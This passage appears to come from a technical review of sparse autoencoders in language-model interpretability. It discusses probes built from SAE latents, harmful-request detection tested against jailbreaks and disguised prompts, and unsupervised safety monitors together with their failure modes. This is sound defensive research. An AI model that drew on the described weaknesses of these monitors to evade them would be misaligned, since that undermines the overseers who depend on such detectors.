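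Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples for latents that did not respond to inserted words. In up to ten rounds per latent, Gemini generated a hypothesis about what the latent detected, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. None of the 248 latents tested met the study's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan or explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

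This is good evidence against calling any of these latents a reasoning detector based on the original comparison. It is weaker evidence about how often the latents fail, because the search looked only for failures. Even if a latent were right on nearly all ordinary text, a capable model might still find a few counterexamples in ten rounds. A linear probe trained to detect reasoning might fail the same way. Running the same search on such a probe would show whether the activations contain a more reliable direction that the SAE has distorted.

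A small steering experiment by Ma and colleagues adds little evidence. When they strongly amplified three of the latents, one at a time, the model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell by 5 to 24 points, but the intervention could simply have disrupted the model.

The results also can't be attributed to irrelevant structure taking up capacity. The latents for "wait" and "let's" may accurately represent real features of the text, and the search may have mislabelled them as reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many latents, in which case no test of individual latents would find it.

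## Classifying with dictionary features: 113 datasets and harmful requests

If information about reasoning is spread across many latents, a classifier that combines them may still find it. Someone who wants to detect a property also rarely cares how many latents that takes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers on SAE latents to answer 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, and compared them with classifiers trained on the raw activations.

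Some of the questions require factual knowledge, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a place in New York City is in Manhattan. Others ask whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one statement follows from another, or whether a headline appeared on the front page. Seven of the datasets come from SAEBench, a set of tests that Karvonen and colleagues built to compare SAEs. SAEBench also measures absorption and how well deleting latents removes unwanted knowledge or spurious cues.

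### From latents to a probe

The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues ran each text through the model and kept the layer 20 activation at the last token, which can incorporate information from all the earlier tokens. The SAE's encoder then turned that activation into latents.

A dictionary can have a million latents, so they first ranked them by how much their average activation differs between the two classes:

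$$s_j = \left|\,\bar z_j^{\,+} - \bar z_j^{\,-}\right|$$

Here the first term is latent j's average on training texts where the answer is yes, and the second is its average where the answer is no. They kept the k latents with the largest differences and fitted a logistic regression to them, usually with k = 16 or 128.

The ranking does not account for how much a latent varies within each class. Suppose a latent that tracks text length averages 20 on positive texts and 18 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 5 in both. Another latent always fires at 1 on positive texts and never on negative ones. The length latent ranks higher because its means differ by 2 rather than 1, even though the other latent separates the classes perfectly. A strongly activating but task-irrelevant latent can therefore displace a relevant one from the classifier when the dictionary contains both. This risk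 is greatest when the classifier uses only one or a few latents.

Kantamneni and colleagues scored every classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (If its activations are normally distributed, the length latent in the example has an AUC of about 0.61.)

The five competing methods, which all used the raw activations, were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, most often performed best. Each method's setting was chosen from ten options using validation data.

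### What SAE probes add

An SAE probe could be useful even if it performs worse than baselines on average, provided a user can tell in advance when it will perform better. Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a user choosing among probes. For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the best validation AUC and recorded its AUC on separate test examples. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection. The change in test AUC is what a user would gain from having the SAEs.

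With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the selection procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The procedure is a little unfair to SAEs because it includes several SAE probes, and each one adds a chance that a probe does well on the validation data by luck. But logistic regression on the raw activations also had a higher mean AUC in a direct comparison.

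This was no surprise, since an SAE discards some of the activation and logistic regression had plenty of examples to learn from. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help when examples are few or misleading, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to fit a wrong pattern than one that can use any direction in the activations. So they created four harder conditions.

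| Condition | What they changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | All methods, with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | All methods, with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind from the training texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

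The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because their validation data would have been corrupted or unrepresentative. Logistic regression had the higher mean AUC in every condition. Adding SAE probes to the other methods produced no meaningful average gain at any amount of data or class balance. Results for scarce data, imbalance and label noise were similar in Llama-3.1-8B.

SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, but a user could not reliably tell which ones. In a post about the project, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels write that they first thought SAEs did better on some very noisy datasets, because they had been choosing the best method by its test score. When they chose by validation score instead, as a real user would have to, the advantage disappeared.

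The last token may also be a poor place to look for something mentioned early in a long text. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a dataset about biological weapons, using each latent's maximum over all the tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. They then gave the baseline access to every token too. If h_t is the activation on token t, their new probe computes

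$$\sum_t a_t\,(v^\top h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\,q^\top h_t}}{\sum_s e^{\,q^\top h_s}}$$

where training sets both q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which does the classifying. With this baseline available, SAE probes won on only 8.7 percent of the datasets. More than half of their apparent advantage had come from reading the whole text.

### A "living room" latent that is silent in French

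The covariate-shift tests changed the language, the names or the difficulty of the texts. One task asked whether a text contains the phrase "living room". The best latent for this task had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts and 0.64 on French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

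They conclude that the latent doesn't represent the concept well enough to generalize. But the latent may represent the English phrase quite accurately, and the dictionary could have another latent for the French one. The training texts were all in English, so they provided no basis for selecting a French latent. A linear probe is also trained without French examples, but it can learn a direction that both languages share, if the model has one. The experiment can't show whether the dictionary lacks a French or multilingual latent or whether the selection step missed it.

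The classifier may also have relied on latents with only an accidental connection to the task. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their written descriptions were to the task, then dropped the least relevant ones. Cutting the eight latents to one raised the AUC on shifted texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question, but did not help on a task about identifying politicians. These gains are small compared with the drop from 0.99 to 0.64, so accidental connections explain little of it.

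The descriptions were also unreliable. The latent that ranked last for "living room", supposedly about laboratory equipment, had an AUC of 0.648 on the French texts, slightly higher than the "living room" latent's.

### Harmful requests in disguise

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked more closely at a single task, detecting whether a user is asking a chat model for something harmful. The label depended only on the request, so a harmful request was still labeled harmful even if the model answered it.

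To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless instructions, such as a request to count its words. A classifier that relies only on alarming words would get these prompts wrong. Some of the jailbreaks and harmless instructions appeared only in the out-of-distribution test, which contained kinds of prompt absent from training.

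| | Training | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), harmless prompts that look toxic, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-playing prompts and an adversarial string of characters | Two other published jailbreaks |
| Harmless instructions | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals; suggest synonyms |
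| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

Linear probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. A linear probe can therefore extract almost all the information needed for this task from the activations.

No single latent from the original Gemma Scope SAEs could fit even the training data well. Classifiers with roughly 5 to 20 latents were nearly perfect on new examples of the kinds seen in training, but distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution test. Smith and colleagues had instead expected sparse classifiers to generalize better than linear probes, because they thought a sparse classifier would pick out the few concepts that matter while a linear probe would also learn accidental features of the training prompts.

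Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs' training data was part of the problem. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had been trained on general text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own replies. They trained new SAEs on real chats and also continued training the existing ones on chats. Each approach closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and in some cases the best single latent came close to the probe's performance.

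### Locating the loss

A short calculation shows where an SAE probe can lose to a linear one. Let w be the direction of a linear probe on the activations, and let d_j be the direction of latent j in the dictionary. The activation h is the reconstruction plus an error, so the probe's score is

$$w^\top h = \sum_j z_j\,(w^\top d_j) \;+\; w^\top c \;+\; w^\top (h - \hat h)$$

The sum runs over all the active latents, each weighted by how far its direction points along w. The constant w^T c doesn't affect the ranking, and the last term is the part along w that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The classifier can therefore lack information for three reasons, each with its own comparison: the information may be missing from the reconstruction, it may be spread over more latents than the classifier is allowed to use, or a few latents may have been enough but the selection step picked the wrong ones.

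| Higher score | Lower score | What the gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | Linear probe on reconstructions | The SAE discarded useful information |
| Linear probe on reconstructions | Best possible classifier with k latents | The information is spread over more than k latents |
| Best possible classifier with k latents | Classifier with k selected latents | The selection missed useful latents |

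Researchers can't find the best set of 16 latents in a dictionary of 131,000 by trying every combination, so they compare several selection rules instead. This can reveal a bad rule, but it can't prove that a good one has found the best set.

Smith and colleagues directly compared activations with reconstructions. The next table shows the AUC lost by using the reconstruction.

| SAE | Training data | New familiar examples | Out-of-distribution test |
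|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The linear probe on raw activations ranked a random harmless request above a random harmful one less than once in 1,000 pairs. With the reconstructions, this happened about once in 20 pairs on the out-of-distribution test. Smith and colleagues take the gap as a sign that SAEs discard relevant information.

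That is plausible, but the reconstructions may still contain a direction that works on new jailbreaks, while training on them favours a different one. On familiar prompts, probes on the reconstructions did almost as well as probes on the activations. Many directions can probably separate the training examples, and only some of them also work on new jailbreaks. Fitting a probe to labelled reconstructions of the out-of-distribution prompts would help to settle this. If that probe scored close to 1 on further prompts of the same kinds, little information would be missing from the reconstructions.

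The improvement from one latent to 20 is evidence that the information is also spread out. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found that AUC rose steadily on most of the 113 datasets as they allowed more latents, up to 512. Among the exceptions, one latent alone identified basketball players with an AUC of 0.94, and another identified fake news with an AUC of 0.97. The fake-news latent seemed to respond to conspiracy theories.

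The method of selecting latents is unlikely to explain the shortfall in the harmful-intent study. Smith and colleagues compared ranking latents by average difference with a penalized regression that considers all the latents together and keeps only a few, and the two gave similar results.

Kantamneni and colleagues ranked latents only by average difference, so the way they selected latents could explain more of the shortfall in their experiments. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) used every latent in the dictionary, combined them across tokens and reduced each to on or off. They reported that these classifiers beat ordinary probes on safety-related data, but their baselines used a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues got worse results when they reduced latents to on or off in their own data.

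### Newer dictionaries and benchmark scores

Better SAE designs might eventually close the gap. To check for progress so far, Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. They used SAEs from SAEBench, trained on Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents each. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

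Reconstruction at a given L0 improved in the same period. Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness, and add that newer designs do not consistently improve results on most of SAEBench's practical tasks either. They suggest training SAEs on losses that favor practical performance, even if reconstruction gets somewhat worse.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports improvements on SAEBench, but they mostly do not carry over to the 113 datasets.

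A high score on a single dataset is also weak evidence that a dictionary has a latent for the relevant distinction. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best single latent on three news-topic datasets and found the same one each time, with an AUC of about 0.99. Its written description mentions mathematical and programming notation, and they attribute its success to text length, which happened to differ between the classes. A dictionary could therefore score very well on such a dataset without any latent for the news topic.

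### Known concepts and unknown ones

Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, at least for a while, and planned to work instead on comparing different versions of a model, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering. Their reasons included the harmful-intent result, other teams' findings that simpler methods beat SAEs at removing knowledge from a model and steering its behaviour, and known defects such as absorption. They still expect SAEs to be helpful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

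Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed the inference in the discussion under their post. He argued that a classifier using a few latents might not generalize better than a linear probe even if the SAE had split every activation perfectly into understandable concepts. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, so a negative result would show a limitation of interpretable classifiers in general and would be little evidence about SAEs.

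Marks would accept a test in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones the classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done something similar with a professions classifier that relied on gender. They deleted the latents that seemed to concern gender, and needed no examples labelled by gender to do so. He sees this as the more promising use of interpretability, because there may be no labelled data that separates an undesirable mechanism from a desirable one. He concedes that deleting gendered words from the texts later turned out to work well too, which made the task a less impressive demonstration than he had thought.

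One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a slightly weaker SAE probe would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAE was poor. The reason doesn't matter to someone who needs a harmful-request detector.

The two sides are partly arguing about different results. Marks's point is a strong objection to the original prediction that sparse classifiers should win, but it doesn't explain why reconstructions gave worse linear probes, since that comparison doesn't limit the number of latents.

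Another commenter questioned the choice of concept. The datasets use a human definition of harmful intent, and the model may have a slightly different concept that agrees with it on 98 percent of prompts. A good SAE would then have a latent for the model's concept. A linear probe can fit the human definition, so it would do better on the human labels even though the latent describes the model more faithfully. The commenter proposed predicting the model's own later behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt, because a poor result on that test would be stronger evidence against SAEs.

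Both teams' data gave some support to the argument in *Position* that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. In an early version of the harmful-intent dataset, some of the harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. Smith and colleagues noticed this accidental cue when a latent for question marks separated the classes well. They removed the cue before comparing methods, which probably improved the linear probe as well, so the final scores understate how useful the SAE was.

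Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. One latent with an AUC of 0.82 fired mainly on periods and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a period, and the human texts with a space.

In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent fired on many mislabelled sentences, such as "He will can go", which the dataset marks as grammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority disagreed with the original label for 25 percent. Native speakers had disagreed with 13 percent of labels in an earlier check, so some of the new disagreements may be the language models' mistakes. On the disputed sentences, the single latent agreed with the majority more often than a classifier with 128 latents did, and both did considerably better than logistic regression. Classifiers trained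 on bad labels reproduce some of the errors, but those errors couldn't affect the latent's direction because it came from unlabelled text.

Linear probes could reveal these problems too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the probe for AI-written text over more than two million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The probe for grammar also picked out mislabelled sentences. SAEs made the discoveries easier, partly because public websites already describe their latents. Kantamneni and Engels think SAEs might have a real advantage when the telling cue is only the second or third most important, because a linear probe combines all its cues in one direction.

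### Detecting unsafe responses without unsafe examples

A safety monitor sometimes has to catch a kind of attack that nobody has labelled yet. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) treats this as anomaly detection. Its detectors learn only from safe examples, about 206,000 for each model, and flag anything unusual.

The simpler of their two methods has four steps:

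1. Convert the activation on the last token of each safe response into SAE latents.
2. Group the safe examples into clusters with similar latents.
3. Keep only the latents that fire most often across all the safe examples.
4. Score a new response by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, counting only those latents.

They tested it on requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks. The table gives mean AUCs for five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

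| Method | Input | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CVDD, an existing cluster-based detector | Activations | 0.692 |
| CVDD | SAE latents | 0.806 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | 0.893 |
| Gaussian mixture | Activations | 0.903 |
| Cluster distance on frequent latents | SAE latents | 0.904 |
| Separately trained mask and SAE adjustment for each cluster | SAE latents | 0.909 |
| Linear probe with labelled unsafe examples | Activations | 0.986 |

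The rise in CVDD's score from 0.692 to 0.806 shows that SAE latents can make unsafe responses easier to detect without unsafe labels. But switching to latents also replaced the representation that CVDD normally trains, so the latents may not account for the whole gain. Two standard detectors on raw activations did better than CVDD on latents, and nearly as well as the best SAE-based method.

Mahalanobis distance includes a correction that CVDD may have needed on raw activations. It divides the squared distance along each principal component by that component's variance, which prevents a few very strong components from dominating, as they can in an ordinary distance. SAE latents may have helped CVDD in a similar way, by spreading a strong component over many coordinates or by ignoring small variations. If so, the raw activations already contained the safety information, but nuisance structure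 interfered with the detector's measure of distance.

Keeping only frequent latents raised the AUC from 0.781 to 0.900 in GPT-oss-20B and from 0.766 to 0.856 in Gemma 4 26B, but made almost no difference in the other models. The Gemma mask contained just 25 latents. Reconstruction favours frequent latents most, and here they were useful. Chen and colleagues' explanation for the results is that each cluster needs only its own small set of latents. But when they selected the most frequent latents separately for each cluster, the mean AUC was 0.790, lower than with one mask for all clusters.

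An unusual response isn't necessarily unsafe. Adding two new kinds of harmless text to the test lowered the simpler method's AUC to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. An AUC below 0.5 means the method tended to rank safe examples as more suspicious than unsafe ones. Adjusting the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1 percent of the unsafe examples and 1 percent of the new harmless ones, raised the AUC to between 0.962 and 0.986, compared with 0.953 to 0.981 for the supervised linear probe. This correction still required a fair number of labels. In Llama 3 8B, a single cluster held more than 60,000 unsafe responses, so at least 600 had to be labelled.

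### Why a weaker probe isn't evidence of crowding out

A classifier limited to 20 latents could do worse than a linear probe even if the dictionary had an accurate latent for every feature in the model and irrelevant structure had displaced none of them. For example, harmful intent might be a judgement that depends on 50 features rather than a feature itself. A linear probe can weigh all 50, but the classifier has to ignore at least 30, so it will probably do worse.

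Even if the reconstruction lost the useful direction, that wouldn't show why. The latents might all have gone to common, task-irrelevant structure, the direction's own latent might never have trained properly, or the limit on active latents might have been too tight.

If a shortage of latents were the main problem, wider dictionaries should make better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million latents and found that width hardly mattered, with a very slight advantage for the narrower ones. This is evidence against a simple shortage of latents for most of their 113 tasks, but it is less informative about rare concepts, which might need a far wider dictionary.

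A higher L0, by contrast, did improve the probes. This is consistent with relevant latents losing active slots to irrelevant ones, but equally consistent with less absorption, less mixing of features or a more accurate reconstruction.

Smith and colleagues tested this more directly in the harmful-intent study. Before continuing to train the SAEs on chats, they reset some of the latents to random values, reasoning that features of general text might already occupy every latent, leaving none for features specific to chat. Resetting made no systematic difference to the probes. Adding the probes' training prompts to the SAEs' training data also made no systematic difference, although it should have made a latent for harmful intent more useful.

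If crowding out were the main cause, at least one of these changes should have helped. However, Smith and colleagues warn that their measurements may have been too noisy to reveal a difference. The extra training was also short, so the reset latents may not have had time to learn anything useful. The benefit of chat data fits with crowding out but, as with the medical dictionaries, could also come from training on more examples of the relevant features.

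A cleaner experiment would remove a dominant nuisance, such as chat formatting, and train a new SAE on the same chats with the same width and L0. If removing the nuisance improved classifiers that use a few latents on the held-out jailbreaks, but didn't improve a linear probe on the raw activations, competition for capacity would be the likely explanation. Neither team reports such a test. The closest is Delisle and Tan's removal of the first principal component, which hardly improved classification from 20 latents.

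## Dictionaries trained for the model's output or for a chosen task

Delisle and Tan changed the activations but kept the reconstruction loss. Another approach is to train on the unmodified activations with a different loss. If the reconstruction loss misallocates capacity, a dictionary trained with a loss that rewards the right structure should achieve more with the same number of latents and the same L0.

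### Matching the model's predictions

Braun and colleagues insert the SAE into the network during training. They replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and compare the new next-token probabilities ŷ with the original ones, y. The loss in this end-to-end training is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \varphi\,\|z\|_1$$

The KL divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and φ is the weight of the usual sparsity penalty. The loss does not include reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer.

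A network could produce the same predictions by a different route, if the reconstruction sets off computations in later layers that the original activation doesn't. A second version therefore adds the reconstruction error at every later layer:

$$\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\big\|\hat h^{(k)} - h^{(k)}\big\|_2^2$$

Here l is the SAE's layer, L is the number of layers, and β sets the weight of the new term. Omitting a direction still doesn't increase the loss if no later layer uses it.

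Braun and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE with 46,080 latents at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The table compares dictionaries that raise the model's prediction loss by similar amounts.

| Training loss | L0 | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

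Output-trained SAEs consistently need far fewer active latents. At any given L0 between 50 and 300, both output-trained versions caused less than 45 percent of the damage caused by the reconstruction-trained SAE.

The reduction in total latents is less certain. A higher learning rate reduced the number of live latents for every type of SAE with little downside, so the count depends partly on training settings. When the researchers matched dictionaries at an L0 of about 40 instead, the one trained only for output had 25,000 live latents and the reconstruction-trained one had 21,000. The reconstruction-trained dictionary in the table also had width to spare, since about 20,000 of its latents were dead.

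The test also measures almost the same thing as the new loss. Braun and colleagues defend this by arguing that a dictionary should explain as much of the network's performance as possible. That is reasonable, but the result can't show whether the dictionary is better for any other purpose.

Training on the output alone made the later layers' activations differ much more from the originals than ordinary SAEs did, and two training runs produced quite different latents. At layer 6, the reconstructions for tokens after the first averaged only 31 percent of the original activations' length. A uniform shrinkage hardly affects the network's next computation because the network rescales activations before each layer processes them. Adding the later-layer term made the latents consistent between runs and brought the later activations about as close to the originals as ordinary SAEs did. Output-based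 training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

### Which latents disappear

Braun and colleagues mapped the latents of the ordinary dictionary together with those of the output-trained dictionary that had the later-layer term, placing similar directions close together. One region held 67 ordinary latents and only three output-trained ones. The latents in this region all helped predict words that open a new sentence, such as "However" and "Moreover", but in different kinds of text, such as recipes or technical writing. In another region, the ordinary dictionary had separate latents for "led by", "killed by" and "Directed by", while the output-trained latents responded to "by" or "from" more generally.

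The difference was reversed in one region, dominated by line breaks and the marker that separates documents, where there were 48 output-trained latents and two ordinary ones. Output training evidently moves latents to where the predictions are sensitive, and those places may not interest a person reading the dictionary.

The clearest case of capacity spent on something unimportant comes from layer 10, where 593 ordinary latents and two output-trained ones pointed away from the first principal component and had no common meaning. When the researchers replaced this component on every token after the first with its value from another text, the KL divergence was only 0.01, the lowest among the top 30 components. The output-trained SAE reproduced the component almost perfectly on the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly on the rest (0.262).

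This supports the claim that training for reconstruction assigns latents to functionally irrelevant variation. But those 593 latents are less than 2 percent of the 33,000 live latents in that dictionary, and the output-trained dictionary had 8,000 fewer live latents. The dominant component therefore explains little of the difference in size between the two dictionaries.

### Better directions or a small correction

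Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested whether output training finds the directions that matter most to a network. If it does, moving an activation along those directions should change the output more than moving it along directions from ordinary dictionaries. Using Braun and colleagues' dictionaries, they picked latents that were inactive in a text, added their directions to the layer 6 activations and measured the change in the model's predictions. With about 30 active latents per token, the purely output-trained directions had the smallest effect. Directions trained with the later-layer term also had less effect than ordinary ones, at least for small additions.

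Lee and Heimersheim suggest that the output-trained directions are spread too evenly over activation space, since GPT-2 is less sensitive to evenly spread random directions than to realistic ones. The test may also be a little unfair, because it adds each direction to a full-sized activation, while the purely output-trained latents were trained to combine into reconstructions about a third as long. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a dictionary with fewer active latents has more influential ones.

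Much of the gain from output training may not require new directions. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on reconstruction, then switched to an equal mix of reconstruction error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20 to 50 percent of the extra prediction loss caused by the reconstructions. On Gemma-2-2B, switching late matched or beat training on the mixed loss throughout for SAEs with 40, 80 or 160 latents allowed to be active.

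Karvonen also tried a rank-2 update, a far more restricted correction that can change the SAE's weights in only two independent ways. It achieved more than half of the improvement. Two shared adjustments can't give thousands of latents new and unrelated features, so the ordinary dictionary must already have contained most of what was needed.

However, Karvonen's loss keeps the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer, a term Braun and colleagues had dropped so that the SAE could leave out structure the later layers don't use. The short correction also did worse than full training when only 20 latents could be active. Karvonen suspects that it needed more data or a different learning rate. Competition for active slots should matter most when the limit is this tight, so the result is also consistent with crowding out.

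The correction improved predictions from the reconstructed activations, but again did not improve results on every task. On SAEBench, it made ReLU SAEs better at classification with single latents and at editing facts, but worse at removing spurious cues.

### Using gradients to choose active latents

TopK SAEs fill their active slots by strength alone, so a weak task feature can miss out however much it affects the model's output.

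Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, change the rule for choosing latents instead of the loss. Let g be the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation, which gives the direction in which a small change would raise that loss fastest. Their SAE ranks latent j by

$$z_j\,\big(1 + \beta\,|d_j^\top g|\big)$$

where z_j is the latent's activation before selection and d_j is its direction. The extra term estimates how much the prediction loss would change if the latent were switched off. Here β controls how much that estimate counts. The SAE still trains on reconstruction error, but it has to reconstruct the activation with latents that affect the output.

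They include the gradient because two changes of the same length can differ by a factor of 1,000 in their effect on the prediction loss, depending on direction. Reconstruction error is the same for both.

They tested the method at layer 7 of GPT-2 small with 15,360 latents. At the same L0, its reconstructions damaged the model's predictions slightly less than an ordinary TopK SAE's did, and reconstruction error was similar. With 32 active latents, 34 percent of the dictionary was dead, compared with 43 percent for TopK and 29 percent for an end-to-end SAE.

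The difference was larger when Olmo and colleagues used latents to steer the model. On average, adding a latent's direction from the gradient-based dictionary raised the probability of the tokens it points towards more than five times as much as adding one from the TopK dictionary. The strongest latents were about equally effective in both dictionaries, but the gradient-based one had fewer latents that did nothing. Three human raters found the two dictionaries about equally easy to interpret.

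In this method, the next token helps determine which latents are active on the current one, because the prediction loss depends on which token actually comes next. This may make the method look better than it should when prediction losses are compared. It also makes the method hard to use on the last token of a prompt, where there is no next token. A monitor could use the model's own predicted token instead, but Olmo and colleagues don't test that.

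### A dictionary built from labels

These methods don't establish how well any sparse dictionary could do on a given task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) estimates this by building dictionaries from labels for indirect-object identification. In this task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom handed a ball to", where the right answer is "Anna".

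Three attributes describe every sentence: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which name comes first. To get the direction for "the recipient is Anna", the researchers average the activations over all sentences with that recipient and subtract the overall average. They then reconstruct an activation as

$$\hat h = \bar h + u_{\text{recipient}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

Exactly three directions are active on each sentence, always with strength 1. The method was applied to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, in the circuit that earlier researchers identified for this task. The reconstructions preserved the model's ability to do the task, and replacing one direction changed one attribute while leaving the others largely unchanged.

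The task therefore fits in a very sparse code. When Makelov and colleagues edited an attribute by removing one latent and adding another, TopK SAEs trained on sentences from the task, also with three active latents, did nearly as well as the supervised dictionary. SAEs with fixed random directions did much worse. Sparsity alone can't explain the weaker results from SAEs trained on general text, described in the first section.

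Their appendix contains one of the most direct tests of crowding out in a language model. One attention head's queries, the vectors that determine which tokens it attends to, represent both the recipient's name and the repeated name. Both affect the model's answer, but the recipient directions are slightly longer. At the best sparsity setting, SAEs found a reasonably accurate latent for 81 to 85 percent of recipient names but only 5 to 10 percent of repeated names. Both ranges come from increasing the width from 1,024 to 8,192 latents.

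When the researchers then subtracted increasing fractions of the recipient directions from the activations, the SAEs found latents for more of the repeated names. The repeated names had not changed, so the stronger feature must have been interfering with the SAEs' ability to find latents for them.

Even 1,024 latents were more than enough, since the setup's 100,000 or so combinations of two names and an order imply only about 200 names in each role. The interference must therefore come from the sparsity penalty or from how the SAE learns. It resembles SimCLR's failure to learn a small digit beside a large one. The interfering feature was itself essential to the task, so a stronger feature can crowd out a weaker one whether or not the stronger one is relevant.

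Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs often split the order of the names, which has only two values, across ten or more latents with no clear meaning. They reproduced this in a toy model, where an SAE with many latents could reach a lower loss than one with the two obvious latents. A reconstruction loss can therefore favour extra latents for one attribute while another attribute has hardly any.

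### Which linear probes survive

Building a supervised dictionary means deciding in advance what each direction should represent. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) sets a looser goal: linear probes should make the same predictions from the reconstructions as from the original activations.

Put n activations in the rows of a matrix X, and let y be a list of n target values, such as 1 for each harmful request and 0 for each harmless one. Ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty λ on large weights, finds the w that minimizes

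$$\frac{1}{n}\|Xw-y\|_2^2 + \lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

Its predictions are K_X y, where

$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

The matrix K_X doesn't depend on the target, so it describes the best probe for every possible task on these activations. Readout distortion is the squared difference between the predictions of a probe fitted to X and one fitted afresh to the reconstructions:

$$\|K_X y - K_{\hat X}y\|_2^2$$

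Deshpande uses two activations to prove that reconstruction error and L0 together don't determine this distortion. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ is 0.5. The first task has targets 1 and 0 on these activations, and the second has targets 0 and 1. For each task, a probe fitted to the original activations predicts 0.5 on the positive example because the penalty shrinks the probe's weights.

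One reconstruction changes the first activation to (1.5, 0) and leaves the second unchanged. The refitted probe for the first task then predicts about 0.69, so the distortion is 0.037 for that task and zero for the second. Another reconstruction makes the same change to the second activation instead of the first. Both reconstructions have a squared error of 0.25, one active latent per activation and the same average distortion over the two tasks, but each preserves a different task.

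The proof covers every λ above zero. It shows that the freedom exists, but not that it matters much in practice. Balestriero and LeCun's Imagenette experiment is better evidence that it does, though only for image autoencoders.

### The cost of omitting a direction

To see which directions the two losses favour, Deshpande replaces the SAE with a simpler compressor that may keep any r directions. Let s be a direction's variance divided by the ridge penalty. Up to a common scale, leaving the direction out costs

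$$\text{squared error: } s \qquad\qquad \text{readout distortion: } \left(\frac{s}{1+s}\right)^2$$

The second cost never exceeds 1. Once a probe can read a direction easily, making it stronger adds little.

| Direction | s | Cost in squared error | Cost in readout distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | 9 | 9 | 0.81 |
| Task direction | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Faint task direction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |

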